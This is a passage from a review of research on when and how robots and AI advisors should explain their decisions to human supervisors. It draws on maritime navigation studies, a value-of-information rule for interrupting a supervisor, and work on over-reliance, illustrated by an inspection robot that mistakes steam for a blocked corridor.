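Suppose the proposal has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 4 for leaving the route, while the alternative has penalties of 9 and 0. The proposal is preferred because its total is lower, at 6 compared with 9. The explanation covers only collision risk, which the software expresses as the closest distance between the ships.

This keeps the explanation short, but the formula can select only an advantage of the proposal, so the officer does not learn that the alternative would have stayed on the route. In the corridor, the same method could report that going east is a minute faster on average and leave out the 0.3 chance of arriving in 4 minutes by going west. A supervisor deciding whether to overrule the robot also needs the best argument for the other plan.

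Four experienced officers each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the planner's proposal for each. All four accepted the first two proposals, which each involved one other ship. In the third encounter, with two ships approaching head-on, three officers declined. They wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one of the standard rules. The planner did not take communication into account, so comparing its costs could not have addressed that option.

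The officers liked the explanations and found it useful to compare an alternative. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the ship's path on the screen was clear enough. Another thought explanations could help officers react faster when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

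Jose and colleagues conclude that it may be best to give such explanations on demand. Their study shows what experienced supervisors notice is missing, but with only four officers and no trials without explanations, it cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions.

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) reached more people with an online survey and analysed 66 complete responses, about half of them from captains or officers of the watch. Respondents assessed pictures of a simple encounter and a more ambiguous one, first without help and then with advice from a "maritime assistant". The assistant's explanation showed how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced its decision.

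Respondents found the output easy to understand, but few said it had changed what they intended to do (a median of 2 out of 5). The explanations may still have been useful, because most respondents had no mistake to correct: their own assessments generally matched the expected answers. The assistant's advice was always correct, so the survey could not show whether respondents would have noticed bad advice. Trust was almost the same in both encounters (p = 0.936).

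In their written comments, some respondents expected the assistant to give young officers confidence and save time. Others worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves, or that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. They also mentioned failed sensors and false satellite positions, which an explanation based on speed and rudder would not reveal.

### Speaking up or waiting for a question

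*Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared rules for when a robot should explain itself. Participants worked on a search-and-rescue task in Minecraft with a remote robot played by one of the researchers.

| Condition | What the robot did when it departed from the plan |
|---|---|
| Always explain | Gave an explanation without waiting for a question |
| Explain if asked | Explained only when the participant requested it |
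| Pull prime | The same, but earlier training had subtly encouraged participants to request information |
| Never explain | Acknowledged requests but gave no explanation |

The training led to more communication than the "always explain" condition, but did not improve the team's performance or shared situation awareness. Both were best when the robot gave a moderate amount of explanation and volunteered information. Asking takes effort, and a person has to notice a problem before asking about it.

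Chiou and colleagues' result and Jose and colleagues' preference for explanations on demand are both compatible with a robot that explains detours unprompted and otherwise waits for questions, although they appear to conflict. "Always explain" applied only to departures from the plan, whereas the officers received explanations for every manoeuvre, including simple ones they already understood.

To follow such a rule, the robot has to recognise what will look like a detour to the supervisor. The kitchen-robot study by Wang and colleagues offers a method based on a survey of 33 people. They read about household situations in which a robot did something unexpected, rated their surprise and said whether they wanted an explanation.

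Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. For example, if half of people wanted an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77% would want one at the next. The analysis appears to treat all 120 answers as independent, although each person gave several, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

People also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. Adding an unnecessary later action lowered this to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that gave only an action scored about 1.5, and those that gave only the overall goal scored about 1.6. A surprised supervisor would probably find "I am going east to read the gauge" just as unhelpful.

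Wang and colleagues' software stores a list of the actions a user expects to follow each action. Before the robot takes its next action, the software checks the list:

1. If the action is on the list, the robot says nothing.
2. If it is not, the robot explains the action and the software adds it to the list.

A robot that starts with an empty list explains every new sequence once. A designer can avoid this by filling in obvious pairs, such as opening a door and then going through it. The software can also keep a separate list for each user.

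In the researchers' main example, a person asks the robot to put cups in the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher before collecting them. The software looks for the conditions that led to this plan, and then for the next action that will change one of them. It finds that the dishwasher is closed and that the robot is about to open it, and uses these two facts as the explanation.

The rule would work well for the inspection robot's first detour. The supervisor expects the robot to walk west after receiving the task, so it would explain the turn before starting to walk. But the software would then add "walk east" to the list. If steam caused the same mistake the next day, the robot would say nothing, because the list records which actions are familiar, not whether the reasons for them are sound. Storing the reason with each action would let the robot explain a familiar turn made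 for a new reason, but it would still say nothing if the same false belief caused the turn again. Wang and colleagues built a prototype but did not test it with users.

A robot could also consider how much the person trusts it when deciding whether to explain. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which AI assistants gave people explanations only when their trust was low. This reduced people's tendency to ignore good advice by 13% to 31% and made their final decisions 10% to 19% more accurate. Explaining every time did not bring similar improvements, and made decisions less accurate in a diagnosis task. The assistants did not control robots, and a supervisor's trust in a robot may be harder to estimate from occasional interventions.

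### What an interruption is worth

Another approach is to calculate how much time the supervisor's knowledge could save. At the junction, the inspection robot expects to take 10 minutes by going east. If someone could tell it whether the west corridor was blocked, it would go west in the three cases out of ten when the corridor was clear, and east in the other seven:

0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 minutes

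Asking would therefore save 1.8 minutes on average, minus the time the supervisor takes to answer. Decision theorists call this saving the *value of information*. The robot could interrupt whenever the saving exceeded a threshold the designer had set, such as half a minute of the supervisor's attention.

| Chance of a blockage | Planned route and time | Time with the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
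| 0.06 | West, 4.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 0.25 | West, 6.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| 0.7 | East, 10 minutes | 8.2 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 0.94 | East, 10 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 0.4 minutes |

This rule would make the robot ask again the next day if the chance was still 0.7, whereas a list of familiar actions would not. The rule would also keep the robot quiet on routine trips.

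The last row shows its weakness. After scanning the steam twice, the robot estimates that the supervisor's answer is worth only 0.4 minutes, so it does not ask, although the answer would save 6. When a robot's model is faulty, its uncertainty is a poor guide to when it needs help. A designer could add a second trigger that does not depend on the model, such as any route that takes at least twice as long as the shortest route would if it were clear.

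### When a robot is wrong but explains itself well

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations can increase over-reliance, because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not judge its content. It cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasoning from GPT-4 led people to defer to incorrect recommendations. Newer models also write fluently when they are wrong.

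*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways to support people making high-stakes decisions with AI advice. Neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice. Information about performance did not help either, and people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants were more likely to believe the robot, and most often assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. The paper describes this as a tendency to overtrust robots, but believing the robot was overtrust only if it was less reliable than the person's memory.

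The experiment with the scouting robot shows that explanations do not always have this effect. The robot's three sensor readings helped people because the readings were different when its verdict was wrong.

That difference offers a way to judge an explanation before testing it on anyone. A designer can take cases in which the robot was right and cases in which it was wrong, generate explanations for both, and check whether a reader could tell them apart. In the corridor, the comparison would look like this:

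| What the supervisor receives | If a pallet is in the way | If it is steam |
|---|---|---|
| Reason explanation | "The west corridor is probably blocked." | The same |
| Confidence | 0.7 | The same |
| Predicted time going west | 11 minutes on average | The same |
| Laser reading | Obstacle halfway along | The same, but the position matches the valve |
| Camera picture | A pallet | A grey cloud |

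The explanations in the top three rows can persuade the supervisor, who would need other knowledge to detect the mistake. The picture could help someone detect it even if they had not heard about the valve.

Some people will still accept the detour without checking it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users check a recommendation before they accept it, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. The inspection robot could ask the supervisor for knowledge it lacks: "Do you know of anything in the west corridor that a laser could mistake for an obstacle?"

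Such a question takes up a few seconds of the three minutes in which turning back would save time. If the robot asked it on every trip, supervisors would soon answer "no" without thinking, so the robot should ask only about detours that matter. Researchers could test the question by having experienced operators supervise a robot that mistakes steam for an obstacle on some trips and meets a real pallet on others. They would then count how often the operators turned the robot back in each case.
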